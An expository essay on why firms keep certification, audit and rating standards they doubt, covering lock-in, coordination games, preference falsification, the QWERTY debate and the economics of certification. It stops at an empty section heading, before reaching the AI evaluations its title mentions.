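# Why firms keep shared certification and audit standards they doubt, and whether third-party AI safety evaluations are locked in the same way

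## What it means to keep a standard one doubts

Firms in many industries pay an outside body to check them and issue a certificate, rating or audit report that customers, investors or regulators will accept. Many of these firms have a low opinion of the checks. Suppose a maker of hydraulic fittings with ninety employees renews its certificate under ISO 9001, the international standard for quality management, every three years. The owner thinks the auditor reads the manual and little else, and she can name two competitors who hold the same certificate and ship bad parts. She renews anyway because her four largest customers will not order from a supplier who lacks it.

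A reader's letter in Quality Digest's *Self-Certification Is Not a Real Thing* describes a medium-sized manufacturer that has held more than 60 certificates for years. Customers still refuse to buy until their own auditors have visited, and the writer thinks a certificate is only marginally better than a firm's own word. Yet *Factors influencing firm propensity for ISO 9001 withdrawal* (2021) reports that a third of certified companies must decide each year whether to renew, and that about 60,000 a year abandon or lose the certificate. Firms evidently find some doubted certificates much harder to give up than others. The question now is how hard it is to give up third-party AI evaluations, which are tests of an AI model by a body other than its developer.

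### The parties and the vocabulary

In ordinary use, a standard is a written set of requirements. ISO's official vocabulary, *Conformity assessment* (2020), defines most of the other terms. Testing follows a set procedure to determine a characteristic of a thing, such as the pressure at which a fitting bursts. An audit gathers information about a firm, process or product and assesses it against requirements fixed beforehand. If the result is favourable, somebody issues a statement that the requirements are met. ISO calls this a declaration when the firm issues it, and certification when the issuer is independent of the firm and has no interest as a user of what is assessed. A certificate is that statement in writing and does not by itself give the reader a legal guarantee.

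A rating places something on a scale, as when Moody's grades a company's bonds. "Evaluation" is a looser word for a test or group of tests, which may not produce a pass or fail verdict. A certificate, test, rating or audit procedure is a shared standard when most firms in a field use it and outsiders recognise it.

Certification involves four parties: the firm being examined, the certifier who examines it, the people who rely on the result, and whoever sets the requirements. The certifier and the body that sets the requirements need not be the same. According to IAF's *self certification is not a real thing*, ISO writes ISO 9001 but does not issue certificates for it. Separate companies, called registrars, do the auditing. (IAF is the International Accreditation Forum, whose members check the certifiers themselves, which is called accreditation.) One organisation can also fill both roles.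 *Intermediaries Revisited* (Barnett 2011) reports that Underwriters Laboratories, the American product-safety body, tested almost 90,000 products in 2009 and had developed more than 1,300 safety standards.

A gatekeeper here is a buyer, investor, insurer or regulator who demands the certificate as a condition of dealing with a firm. Barnett and other legal scholars use the word for the certifier instead. ISO defines independence as freedom from another party's control or authority. A certifier can apparently meet that definition even when the firm it checks chooses it and pays its fee. This auditee-pays arrangement is common and causes much of the doubt.

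### What people doubt

One complaint is that the test measures the wrong thing. Academics share a standard open to this complaint, the journal impact factor, which is the average number of citations a journal's recent articles receive. Many academics believe that promotion committees give it weight when judging a scholar's work, although it describes the journal and gives little information about any one paper in it.

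A different complaint is that the certifier is careless, unskilled or too close to the client. Someone can make this complaint about an auditor and still think the accounting rules are sound. Barnett lists many such failures, including those of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that did not stop the energy company Enron from hiding its financial condition in off-balance-sheet vehicles, and of the rating agencies, which were slower than the market to recognize that Enron was insolvent.

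Or the firm may pass an honest and sensible audit and then carry on as before. *Corporate Greening Through ISO 14001*, a study of organisations using the international environmental management standard, found something close to this in most of its cases. Daily practice stayed somewhat disconnected from the written system, and employees had only a vague understanding of it. But rigorous compliance often brought real improvements, mainly technical and administrative.

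These complaints call for different repairs. A more honest certifier doesn't fix a bad measure, and a better measure helps little if staff prepare for audit week and forget the system afterwards. Barnett reports that Wall Street professionals typically dismiss ratings, fairness opinions and similar documents because they repeat what the market already knows, or because whoever wrote them is conflicted or ill-informed. His evidence is thin, consisting of his own experience as a corporate lawyer and the tone of the financial press. If he is right, people who agree that ratings are weak may still disagree about what to do. Someone who thinks ratings are redundant would abolish them, while someone who thinks they are conflicted would change who pays for them.

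### Who knows about the doubt

Forty suppliers may all think poorly of the same certificate, yet each may keep quiet and assume its opinion is unusual. Their doubt is then widely shared but still private. It is common knowledge only if every supplier has the doubt, knows that the others have it, knows that the others know, and so on. The doubt can become common knowledge if all forty laugh together at a joke about the certificate at a trade association dinner, but not if each confides separately in the same consultant.

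What people value can differ from what they think their peers value. *Why we publish where we do* (Niles, Schimanski and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 338 faculty members in the United States and Canada about what mattered to them when they chose a journal, and what they thought mattered to their peers. On a scale from 1 to 6, respondents rated the impact factor 4.29 for themselves and 4.77 for their peers, and how often others cite the journal 3.87 and 4.57. They rated readership higher for themselves (5.02) than for their peers (4.60).

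If the respondents resemble their peers, they overestimate how much the profession cares about the metric. But the gap is only about half a point, and their own rating of 4.29 does not suggest contempt for it. Some respondents may also have understated their interest in prestige, since caring about readers sounds better. The difference by rank may be more informative. Untenured academics rated the impact factor 4.61 and tenured academics rated it 4.18, and promotion committees consist mostly of tenured academics.

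Whether people know that others share their doubts about a standard affects what could lead them to abandon it. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis imagine two ways that consumers could have ended up with VHS video recorders while preferring the rival format, Beta. In the first, most consumers prefer Beta but don't know that others do too. In the second, everyone understands that switching would be worth the cost, yet everyone still owns VHS. (Liebowitz and Margolis regard both cases as fiction because they do not accept that VHS was the worse format.) A published opinion poll might end the first situation, but in the second it would only tell people what they already know.

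Knowing what the others think may therefore not be enough. *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2006) argues that users scattered over several incompatible products also need someone who can focus their attention on one alternative. In the early twentieth century, for example, the specifications of car parts were neither secret nor proprietary, so any manufacturer could have copied another's. Doing so alone was apparently not worthwhile, but it became worthwhile once manufacturers met and agreed to standardise.

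### When persistence is lock-in

Economists call a situation an equilibrium when no one in it gains by changing alone. Everyone driving on the left is an equilibrium, and so is everyone driving on the right. People can end up in the worse of two equilibria. Joseph Farrell and Paul Klemperer point out that people in a bad equilibrium would gain by moving together, but no individual would gain by moving alone. Farrell and Garth Saloner coined the term "excess inertia" for cases where an industry keeps an old standard even though it would be better off if everyone switched.

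For a certificate or any other shared standard, lock-in requires three conditions:

1. No firm gains by leaving alone.
2. Most would prefer that all moved.
3. A feasible alternative exists.

Let *a* be a firm's yearly profit when everyone keeps the certificate, *s* its profit if it alone drops out, and *m* its profit, after switching costs, if the whole industry moves. The first condition is that *s* is no greater than *a* for any firm, and the second is that *m* is greater than *a* for most of them. The third is that the alternative is real and that getting everyone to agree costs less than the move would gain them. Suppose the fittings maker earns €100,000 now, would earn €30,000 if she alone dropped the certificate and lost her big customers, and would earn €106,000 if the whole trade moved. She would lose €70,000 by going first and gain €6,000 by moving with the rest. The move is worthwhile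 if the negotiations cost each firm €2,000, but not if they cost €10,000.

Whether "most" users want to drop a certificate depends on who counts as a user. Barnett counts sellers, buyers and regulators, because sellers show the certificate and the others rely on it instead of doing their own inspection. Suppliers might want to drop a certificate that suits their customers very well. They would be right to feel stuck, but it would not follow that the market as a whole was in a bad equilibrium.

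Switching costs and network effects commonly make it expensive for a firm to leave a shared standard on its own. A switching cost is what a user must spend or lose to change from one standard or certifier to another. A supplier who switches has to learn what records the new certifier requires, her customers have to learn to read its reports, and both have to find out whether it is any good. She would bear her part of this even if no other supplier held the old certificate. A network effect makes a standard worth more to each user as more others use it. A purchasing clerk who sees the same certificate from forty suppliers can file it in a minute, while an unfamiliar report may take an afternoon.

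Farrell and Klemperer split the network effect into two parts. An extra user benefits existing users and also gives everyone else a stronger reason to join. The second effect can occur without the first. A shop that takes credit cards gains nothing when a rival starts to take them too, and may well lose trade. But a shop that still refuses cards loses more, so it has more reason to accept them. Certificates can work the same way. If thirty-nine of forty suppliers hold a certificate, it no longer sets any of them apart from the others, but the fortieth has to explain why it doesn't have one.

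The first two conditions can be measured, at least where the users are consumers. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which more than 1,000 American college students made choices, with real money at stake, about deactivating TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. The average TikTok user wanted $55 to leave while everyone else stayed. The price fell to $39 when the researchers said they would ask the other participants on campus to leave too, and the $16 difference measures the network effect. The same users would have paid an average of $24 for a shutdown that covered every participant on campus, including themselves. On Instagram the three figures were $47, $37 and $6.

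Even here, whether the second condition holds depends on how preferences are measured. In money terms, 60 percent of TikTok users and 46 percent of Instagram users put a negative value on the platform's presence on campus. Instagram users would on average pay for a shutdown, although the majority would not. The order reversed when the researchers asked users whether they would prefer a world without the platform, with 33 percent of TikTok users and 57 percent of Instagram users saying yes. Heavy use alone doesn't indicate a trap, since only 5 percent of respondents preferred a world without Maps, the comparison app.

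In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, the academic version of the study, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) point out that the usual estimates of what consumers gain from a product take everyone else's use as given. The platforms looked beneficial by that measure, but harmful once the researchers counted the losses that users impose on nonusers. Similarly, a firm that pays its renewal fee reveals that *a* is greater than *s*, but the payment is no evidence about *m*.

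The third condition, which comes from the sceptics Liebowitz and Margolis, is that a feasible arrangement for reaching a better outcome exists, or once existed, and people fail to use it. Only then do they call the result an avoidable error. They accept that history shapes which standard people use, and that people often regret a choice they made with the best information they had, but they count neither as an avoidable error. If the only obstacle is that bringing everybody together would cost too much, they conclude that the switch costs more than it is worth. The argument is sound, but it can be stretched until lock-in becomes impossible by definition, because any failure to switch is then taken as proof that switching would have cost too much. Estimating the cost of the arrangement separately avoids this problem, and for the car-parts makers that cost was some meetings.

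### Cases that fall short

Each of three invented cases fails one condition. In the first, a maker of garden furniture pays €9,000 a year for a quality certificate that a former director introduced. It sells to garden centres, none of which has ever asked to see the certificate. The firm would save €9,000 a year by dropping the certificate even if no other firm did, so the first condition fails and the firm is only following a habit. Liebowitz and Margolis give the example of a person who once parted their hair on the left and does so for life, regardless of how other people part theirs. Firms seem to notice this sort of waste eventually. In the ISO 9001 withdrawal study, a survey of 221 certified companies, a lack of external benefits was one of the main factors behind a tendency to give up the certificate.

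Suppose thirty boatyards complain about a hull inspection that misses one bad weld in five. A scan that misses only one in fifty costs six times as much. No yard could drop the inspection alone, because insurers want it, but when the trade association asks whether all thirty should change to the scan, twenty-four say no. The second condition therefore fails. The yards' complaints are compatible with a sensible decision to keep an imperfect but useful inspection. Barnett makes the general point that perfect accuracy is never the right goal once one counts the cost of checking.

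Eighty makers of recycled packaging depend on a certificate that an auditor issues after reading delivery notes. They all know the notes are easy to forge, but no buyer will take uncertified packaging. All eighty would gladly switch to a laboratory test that could tell recycled plastic from new, but nobody has invented one, so the third condition fails. The makers need research to develop such a test, and coordinating with each other won't solve that problem.

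Legal compulsion is harder to tell from lock-in, because it can feel the same to the firm. A lift operator whose country requires a yearly inspection gains nothing by skipping it, and may know of a better system across the border. But the penalty for skipping it does not shrink when other operators skip it too, whereas under lock-in a firm loses less by leaving as others leave. The fittings maker would drop ISO 9001 if every other supplier already had, but the lift operator would still have to book the inspector whatever other operators did. Many real arrangements mix the two. In one of Barnett's examples, the American government's Medicare programme treats approval by a recognised private body as proof that a hospital meets its conditions for payment. The law sets the conditions, but hospitals could still be locked in to one of the private bodies that approve them.

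## Why no firm moves first even when all would gain

Two suppliers are enough to produce lock-in. Suppose suppliers A and B both hold an old certificate and could each switch to a better inspection. The table gives each firm's yearly profit in thousands of euros, with A's first.

| | B keeps the old certificate | B changes |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the old certificate** | 100, 100 | 95, 30 |
| **A changes** | 30, 95 | 106, 106 |

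Neither firm would drop the old certificate alone, just as the fittings maker would not. But once both have switched to the new inspection, either would lose 11 by going back alone, so the new inspection is also an equilibrium.

The old certificate can survive because a firm loses far more by changing alone than it gains if both change. Compared with staying put, A gains 11 by changing if B changes too, and loses 70 if B doesn't. If they have to decide at the same time, A should change only if it is more than 86 percent sure that B will. B faces the same calculation, and after years of watching A renew, it has little reason to be that sure. Railway companies have been in a similar position, according to *Path Dependence*, an article on the economic history site EH.net. New lines nearly always took the gauge of the lines they connected with, even when engineers favoured another, and established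 companies were reluctant to change gauge unless their neighbours did too.

Real firms don't have to decide at the same moment, though. If A changes first and B sees it, B earns 106 by following and 95 by staying, so it follows. A can foresee this and change safely, so both drop the old certificate even though the payoffs are the same as before. The existence of two equilibria is therefore not enough to explain why firms keep waiting for each other.

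### When every firm knows what the others want

*Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* (Farrell and Saloner, 1985) concludes that the benefits of a common standard cannot trap an industry in an inferior one if all the firms have the same preferences and complete information, meaning that each knows what every other firm would gain or lose. The argument uses backward induction, which starts from the last decision and works back to the first.

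In a simple example, forty suppliers decide in turn whether to switch to a new standard, each seeing what the earlier ones did. Every supplier would rather have all forty on the new standard than all forty on the old, and finds either standard more valuable when more firms use it. If the first thirty-nine have switched, the fortieth can join them or keep the old standard alone. Keeping it alone is worse for that supplier than sharing it with everyone, which is already worse than everyone using the new standard, so the fortieth switches too.

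Once the first thirty-eight suppliers have changed, the thirty-ninth knows that the fortieth will follow if it changes too, which gives it the outcome it likes best. If it stays, at most one other supplier will remain on the old standard with it, so it changes. The same reasoning applies to the thirty-eighth supplier and to each one before it, so the first supplier changes knowing that the other thirty-nine will follow.

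This casts doubt on one of the two VHS stories that Liebowitz and Margolis invented, in which everyone knows that switching would be worth the cost and yet nobody switches. If buyers could watch one another and move in sequence, they should switch. But the first supplier to move has to trust the reasoning of every supplier after it. Farrell and Klemperer accept that sequential choice removes the starkest traps only "if one trusts long chains of backward induction". If the first supplier thinks each of its thirty-nine successors is 98 percent likely to follow, independently of the others, the chance that all of them do is about 45 percent.

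### When preferences are private

Farrell and Saloner then drop the assumption that firms know each other's preferences. In their model, two firms act over two periods. In the first, each firm can change or wait. In the second, a firm that waited can see what the other did and decide whether to follow. A firm that changes cannot change back.

An invented example shows how this works. Each firm has an eagerness *i*, a number between 0 and 1. It knows its own number but knows only that the other firm's is equally likely to lie anywhere in the range. The payoffs, compared with leaving things as they are, are these:

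| Outcome | Payoff to a firm with eagerness *i* |
|---|---|
| Both firms change | 100*i* − 40 |
| It changes alone | 100*i* − 90 |
| It stays and the other changes | −10 |
| Neither changes | 0 |

A firm that has waited and sees that the other has changed can follow and get 100*i* − 40, or stay behind and get −10. Following is better if *i* is at least 0.30, so firms below 0.30 never move. Firms between 0.30 and 0.40 are reluctant followers. They would have preferred that nobody change, since 100*i* − 40 is negative for them, but staying behind would be worse.

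Deciding whether to start is harder, because the result depends on the other firm's number. If the other firm will start anyway, both change whatever this one does. If the other would follow but not start, starting yields 100*i* − 40 and waiting yields nothing. If the other firm's number is below 0.30, the firm that starts changes alone and loses 90 − 100*i*.

Call the lowest eagerness at which a firm starts *t*. The other firm will follow without starting with probability *t* − 0.30, and will never move with probability 0.30. A firm exactly at *t* must find the expected gain and the expected loss equal:

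(*t* − 0.30)(100*t* − 40) = 0.30(90 − 100*t*)

This simplifies to 100*t*² − 40*t* − 15 = 0, which gives *t* ≈ 0.636. To check, a firm at 0.636 has a 0.336 chance of gaining 23.6 and a 0.30 chance of losing 26.4, and both products are about 7.9. Firms above roughly 0.64 therefore change first, and those between 0.30 and 0.64 change only after another firm has. A firm above 0.90 would change even if it were certain to be alone. A very prestigious member of an industry might be willing to do this, and Yale Law School, which withdrew from the best-known American law-school ranking, is a possible example.

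Suppose both firms are at 0.55. Each would gain 15 from a joint change and would follow at once if the other started. But a firm that starts has a 70 percent chance of gaining 15 and a 30 percent chance of losing 35, so its expected gain is zero. Waiting is worth about 5.5, because there is a 36 percent chance that the other firm will start. So both firms wait, and neither gains anything. This is called excess inertia, and it occurs whenever both firms lie between 0.40 and 0.64. Such pairs make up about 15 percent of those in which both firms want the change.

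The caution is reasonable, because if a firm at 0.70 starts and its partner turns out to be at 0.20, the starter loses 20 and the partner loses 10.

This inertia depends on the firms that would never follow. If there were none, so that every firm was at 0.30 or above, any firm that started could be certain that others would follow. Every firm above 0.40 would then start, and the inertia would disappear. But if even 5 percent of firms would never move, and the rest are spread evenly between 0.30 and 1, the starting threshold rises from 0.40 to about 0.48, and two firms at 0.45 are stuck. Each would follow if the other started, but neither starts because the other might be a firm that never moves. A small supplier might suspect this of a large competitor that has built its sales pitch around the old certificate.

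### Taking a straw vote

If the problem is that firms don't know each other's preferences, the obvious remedy is to ask. Farrell and Saloner also consider this case, in which both firms say at the same time, before either acts, whether they would like a joint change. Neither is bound by its answer.

In the example, firms above 0.40 say yes and the others say no. They have no reason to lie, because a false yes could help bring about a change the firm doesn't want, and a false no could discourage one it wants.

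When both firms say yes, each learns that the other is above 0.40 and would certainly follow, so either can safely move first. The two firms at 0.55 now change and gain 15 each. All other pairs in which both firms say yes also change and gain.

When the answers differ, the firm that said yes has received bad news. Its partner is somewhere below 0.40, and three quarters of the firms in that range would never follow. Starting is now worth

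0.25(100*i* − 40) + 0.75(100*i* − 90) = 100*i* − 77.5

so the firm starts only if its eagerness is above 0.775. Before the vote 0.64 was enough. Take a firm at 0.70 whose partner is at 0.35. Without a vote the eager firm starts and the reluctant one follows, for a combined gain of 25 (30 for one and −5 for the other). After a vote the eager firm stays where it is and the 25 is lost.

The vote therefore removes inertia between firms that agree but adds it between firms that don't. In this example the net effect is favourable, because joint changes rise from 37.7 to 40.5 percent of all pairs, and cases in which one firm changes and the other doesn't follow fall from 21.8 to 13.5 percent. With other numbers, a vote can reduce joint changes. A vote suits an industry where most firms share a doubt better than one where a few enthusiastic firms have been persuading lukewarm ones to change.

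### Doubts that firms hide

Firms in the example answer honestly because they care only about whether the change happens. But a supplier that calls the certificate worthless at a trade association meeting, in front of its certifier and its biggest customer, may suffer for the remark whether or not the change happens.

The economist Timur Kuran, in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), uses the term "preference falsification" for misstating what one wants because of social pressure. Preference falsification makes the problem worse than in Farrell and Saloner's model, where firms merely lack information about one another, because it gives them misleading information, such as thirty-nine renewals and thirty-nine websites with the certifier's logo.

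Kuran's *Now Out of Never* (1991) uses this idea to explain why the East European revolutions of 1989 surprised nearly everyone. The same reasoning applies to suppliers. Suppose each of ten suppliers will criticise the certificate openly once a certain number of others have, and the numbers are 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 10. One supplier speaks up, nobody joins it, and the certificate looks secure. Now suppose a bad audit annoys one of the suppliers that was waiting for two others, so that it now needs only one. It joins the first critic, a third supplier follows, then a fourth, until nine of the ten have spoken. The industry's private opinion has barely changed. An anonymous survey beforehand would have found plenty of doubt in both cases, but nobody could have used it to predict which would end in open revolt.

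People may also publicly defend norms they privately doubt. Robb Willer, Ko Kuwabara and Michael Macy tested this in *The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms* (2009), using a wine tasting in one experiment and the evaluation of an academic text in another. Participants who had gone along with a group's judgement under social pressure then publicly criticised the lone dissenter. In a further experiment, observers took such criticism as a sign that the critic sincerely agreed with the group, which gives conformists who want to look sincere a motive to criticise dissenters.

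A supplier who privately doubts a certificate could have the same motive for criticizing a competitor who drops it. But suppliers, unlike people tasting wine in a laboratory, also have a commercial reason to criticize competitors, and it would be hard for an outsider to tell the two motives apart.

### The typewriter keyboard

Economists have argued for four decades over whether the typewriter industry got stuck with an inferior keyboard standard. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) argues that it did. Christopher Latham Sholes rearranged the keys of his typewriter around 1870 to stop its typebars from jamming, and Remington began to manufacture it in 1873. At the start of the 1880s there were probably not many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States. Some rival machines had no typebars to jam, and the ten letters on their home row were enough to write over 70 percent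 of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of those machines began to offer QWERTY as well.

David's explanation starts with touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s and which typists learned on Remington's QWERTY keyboard. A typist's skill is useful only on a machine with the same layout, so each new QWERTY typist gave employers a reason to buy QWERTY machines, and each machine gave the next learner a reason to choose QWERTY. Retraining was expensive for typists, but manufacturers could rearrange their keys cheaply, so the manufacturers switched to QWERTY.

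He compares the process to drawing balls from an urn and returning each one together with another of the same colour. The early draws are a matter of luck, but they shift the odds of all the later ones. If this effect is strong enough, one colour eventually takes over, and nobody can predict which.

David bases his claim that QWERTY is the wrong standard largely on the keyboard that August Dvorak patented in the 1930s. US Navy experiments in the 1940s had apparently shown that retraining typists on it recovered its cost within ten days of full-time work.

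Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, replied that there is virtually no evidence that QWERTY is worse. They had trouble finding the Navy report and eventually got a copy from an organisation of Dvorak enthusiasts. According to their 1996 article in Reason, *Typing Errors*, the report found that fourteen typists retrained on Dvorak for 83 hours went from 32 to 56 words a minute, a gain of 75 percent, while eighteen given more training on QWERTY gained 28 percent. But the report compared the Dvorak group's first test with its last, and the average of the QWERTY group's first four tests with the average of its last four. Liebowitz and Margolis calculate that averaging the early tests alone cut the QWERTY group's measured gain by almost half. A later investigator, Earle Strong, reported that Dvorak had conducted the experiment himself.

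Strong ran his own test for the US government in 1956. Ten typists needed well over 25 days, at four hours a day, to get back to their old speed on the new keyboard. They then kept training alongside ten QWERTY typists of matching skill, who improved faster. The sample was small, but the design was much better than the Navy's, and it tested the choice an employer faces between retraining typists on a new keyboard and training them further on QWERTY.

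Liebowitz and Margolis also argue that a company with a large typing pool could have switched without waiting for anyone, because it owned its typewriters and employed its typists. A ten-day payback would mean a return of about 2,200 percent a year. David had argued that businesses seldom train staff in skills they can take to another employer. That is a good reason to avoid an investment that takes five years to pay off, but a company that recovered its costs in ten days would do so before most of its typists had found another job. Either the benefit was much smaller than the Navy reported, or a great many employers overlooked it.

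*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Galbraith and Kay, 2025) challenges the idea that QWERTY began as an accident. Neighbouring typebars could clash on Sholes's machine, so he needed to assign them letters that seldom occur together in English. In the 145,000 words of Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi*, QWERTY produces 146 such clashes, while Dvorak would have produced 2,358. QWERTY thus seems to have been a very good design for that machine. But machines of that type lost their dominance around 1900, and a standard can outlive the reason for adopting it. Galbraith and Kay think QWERTY has lasted because it is still efficient. Their evidence for this is thinner, since they compare how well different keyboards alternate the hands using only ten common letter pairs and five common triplets.

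Farrell and Klemperer take a middle position. Suppose QWERTY is 5 percent slower than Dvorak and a typist spends a fifth of her working time typing. She gives up 1 percent of her earnings by learning QWERTY. Beginners have no old habits to unlearn and still choose QWERTY, so using the common keyboard must be worth at least that much to them, even though most people type on their own machine or their employer's. The calculation shows nothing if QWERTY isn't slower, but Farrell and Klemperer answer that many people believe Dvorak is better and would adopt it if they didn't think the network effect outweighed its advantage.

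They also separate two ways of leaving QWERTY. In a gradual switch, only beginners learn the new keyboard, and the early ones lose most from being out of step with everyone else. In a coordinated switch, everyone changes at once. Beginners would gain, but trained typists would have to relearn and might well lose overall. So even if Dvorak is somewhat better, the keyboard is a poor example of an industry where everyone would gain by moving but no one moves first. The evidence for a large, avoidable loss is weak, but there is a better case that a modest network effect can keep people on a standard that many of them believe is second best.

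### From keyboards to certificates

In David's account of QWERTY, the important link is between typists and employers, not among typists. Certification works the same way. Suppliers get the certificate that buyers ask for, and buyers ask for the one that suppliers have, so neither side can easily change alone. Keyboard makers switched to QWERTY because switching was cheap. A supplier is usually in the same position, because it can add another certificate more easily than it can persuade four large customers to rewrite their purchasing rules.

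A straw vote among suppliers may therefore involve the wrong people. Forty suppliers could learn that they all want to change and still not know whether any buyer would accept the new inspection. The first supplier to switch needs buyers to follow, and a purchasing department may be the one that refuses to give up the old inspection.

Competition for those buyers also changes the payoffs. In the table at the start of this section, the firm that stayed behind earned 95, less than it would have earned by following. That is reasonable for a keyboard or a railway gauge, which loses value as others abandon it. But when a supplier drops a certificate that buyers insist on, its rival may pick up the lost orders. If B earns 130 instead of 95 by staying when A changes, it won't follow, because following would earn it only 106. A foresees this and doesn't change. Both would still prefer 106 each to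 100 each, but complete information and a straw vote no longer help them. They would need a binding agreement, or a buyer who changes the requirement for everyone at once.

A rival that keeps the certificate probably gains less of an advantage as more suppliers drop it. If thirty-five of forty have dropped it, buyers may not be able to fill their orders from the remaining five and will have to accept something else in its place. A certificate might therefore easily survive one or two departures but be fragile after twenty.

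Switching certificates is easier than switching keyboards, because a supplier can hold two certificates at once. Farrell and Klemperer make this point about shops, where accepting several kinds of payment card weakens the network effect of each. A supplier that wants to try the new inspection can pay for both, risking a second fee rather than its biggest customers. But if every supplier does this, buyers have no reason to stop asking for the old certificate, and the industry may end up paying for two.

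Galbraith and Kay report that secretarial schools often certified typists at 30 or 40 words a minute with few errors, and that a job seeker gained nothing by typing much faster than the minimum. Employers could not use the certificate to tell an adequate typist from an excellent one, so a faster keyboard would not have helped a beginner get hired.

The biggest difference between giving up a quality certificate and switching from QWERTY to Dvorak is what other people conclude from it. People don't assume that someone who learns Dvorak was bad at QWERTY, but a buyer cannot easily tell whether a supplier gave up its certificate because the audits were useless or because it was about to fail one.

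## Why a firm without the certificate is assumed to be worse

Buyers who can't see how good a product is have to guess, and a missing certificate is one of the few clues they have. The economics of this guess began with *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970), which models the sale of used cars. An owner knows whether a car is good or a lemon (a bad one), but buyers don't, so good and bad cars sell at the same price.

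In Akerlof's example, cars of every quality from 0 to 2 are equally common. An owner values a car at its quality and a buyer values it at one and a half times that, so every car ought to be sold. Suppose the price is 1. Owners of cars worth more than 1 keep them, the cars on offer average 0.5, and a buyer will pay only 0.75. If the price falls to 0.75, more owners withdraw, the average falls to 0.375, and buyers will pay only about 0.56. At any price, the average car on offer is worth three quarters of that price to a buyer, so nobody buys. This is called adverse selection, which means that the going price attracts mainly the sellers that buyers most want to avoid.

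A trusted certifier could fix such a market by separating the good cars from the lemons. But Akerlof noted that the certifier must be credible, and he thought unreliable schools harmed their students because employers could not trust what the schools certified. He also warned that private certifiers tend to be large and can concentrate power.

### When silence counts against a firm

Suppose five firms make the same product at qualities of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, measured by what a fully informed buyer would pay. Buyers know there is one firm of each quality but not which is which. A certifier offers a free, accurate test.

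If no firm takes the test, each sells at the average, 60. The firm at 100 therefore takes it and sells at 100. The other four would then sell at their average, 50, so the firms at 80 and 60 take it too. The last two would each sell at 30, so the firm at 40 also takes it. Only the firm at 20 remains untested, and buyers are right to treat an untested firm as the worst.

Economists call this unravelling. It is the purest case of adverse inference, in which outsiders conclude that a firm without a certificate would probably have failed certification. *Certification Design with Common Values* (Asseyer and Weksler, 2024) traces the idea to work by Kip Viscusi, Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and Paul Milgrom between 1978 and 1981.

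The argument depends on the test being cheap and hard to fake, every firm knowing its own quality and choosing whether to take the test, and buyers drawing the right conclusion from a missing certificate. If any of these conditions fails, a missing certificate is usually weaker evidence of low quality.

Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that unravelling stops early when disclosure is costly. Suppose the test costs 25. The firms worth 20 and 40 can then both stay untested and sell at their average value of 30, because the firm worth 40 would clear only 15 by taking the test. The firm worth 60 still takes it, because it clears 35. Buyers know that some firms skip the test only because it is expensive.

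Ronald Dye's 1985 model covers sellers who don't know their own quality or have no evidence of it. Suppose half of all firms are in this position, whatever their true quality, and buyers can't tell which. A firm that knows its quality is 20 or 40 can then withhold its evidence and pass for one of them. A firm without a certificate sells at about 51, only 9 below the overall average. Even if one firm in ten lacks evidence, the price of a firm without a certificate rises from 20 to about 34. Ignorance is a believable excuse for a young firm that has never been audited, but much less so for one that stops after passing audits for nine years.

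If weak firms can forge or buy a passing result, buyers learn little from whether a firm has a certificate. What buyers can infer also depends on who orders the test. *Who Should Pay for Certification?* (Stahl and Strausz, 2010) shows that certification works as a signal when the seller pays for it and as an inspection when the buyer does. If a certificate is missing because the buyer chose not to order a test, the buyer learns nothing about the seller from its absence.

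Buyers may also be too trusting. *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) tested this in a laboratory game where one player saw a number and could either report it truthfully or say nothing, and the other player guessed the number. Senders earned more from high guesses and receivers from accurate ones, so in theory senders should report every number except the lowest. After 45 rounds in which players switched between roles, many senders still withheld low numbers, and receivers still guessed too high when senders said nothing. Receivers improved when they were told the true number after each round, or shown how often senders had disclosed each number. A purchasing manager gets some of this feedback when parts fail, so she may be more suspicious of silence than a shopper who buys one dishwasher a decade.

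Jin and colleagues also list reasons other economists have proposed for a firm's silence. If a certificate has only one grade, the best firms may skip it so that buyers do not confuse them with the middling firms that rush to get it. A firm with good results may also decline to publish them because it would have to explain itself if it later stopped. For the same reason, a firm can refuse a certificate at the start more easily than it can give one up.

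### An empty certificate that nearly everyone buys

So far we have assumed that the test is accurate. In *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, Lizzeri (1999) asked what a certifier would choose to reveal if it had no competitors and wanted only profit.

In Lizzeri's model, every seller knows its own quality, and the certifier can measure it perfectly. The certifier announces a fee and a rule for what it will tell buyers, and it keeps to both. Sellers then decide whether to pay the fee. Buyers know the fee and the rule, and they pay what they expect the product to be worth. Lizzeri found that the certifier does best by revealing only whether quality is above some minimal standard, and that it can still capture a large share of the gains from trade.

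In *Informative Certification*, Celik and Strausz (2026) consider the extreme case of a certificate that contains no information. Every seller except the very worst buys it. Buyers therefore assume that a seller without it is the worst and that a seller with it is roughly average, and the certifier sets its fee equal to the difference.

The same thing can happen to the five firms. Suppose anyone who pays can get the certificate. Its value then comes entirely from what buyers believe about firms without it. If all five firms hold it, each sells at 60. If buyers assume a firm without it is worth 20, each firm will pay up to 40 to keep it, including the firm worth 100, even though the certificate doesn't show that this firm is better than the others. If buyers instead assume a firm without it is average, that firm would sell at 60 either way, and the certificate would be worth nothing.

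Buyers are correct to take an uncertified firm for a 20 if the fee rises to 50 and only the firm at 20 stays out. The other four firms then average 70 and clear 20 each after the fee, which is what they would get without the certificate. When every firm is certified, the same belief may look arbitrary because buyers have never met an uncertified firm. In both cases, the certifier collects 200 of the 300 that buyers pay in total.

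Lizzeri shows that competition between certifiers can reverse this result and lead to full revelation. Suppose the empty certificate costs 10 and a rival offers an accurate test for 5. The firm at 100 nets 50 with the certificate and would net 95 with the test, so it switches, and the firm at 80 does too. The remaining three average 40 and net 30 each, so the firm at 60 leaves for 55. The firm at 40 then prefers 35 to the 20 it would net by staying. Unravelling starts again because the best firms now have a better option. This works only if buyers understand and trust the new test, and if the rival doesn't attract clients by being lenient.

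### Leaving on principle

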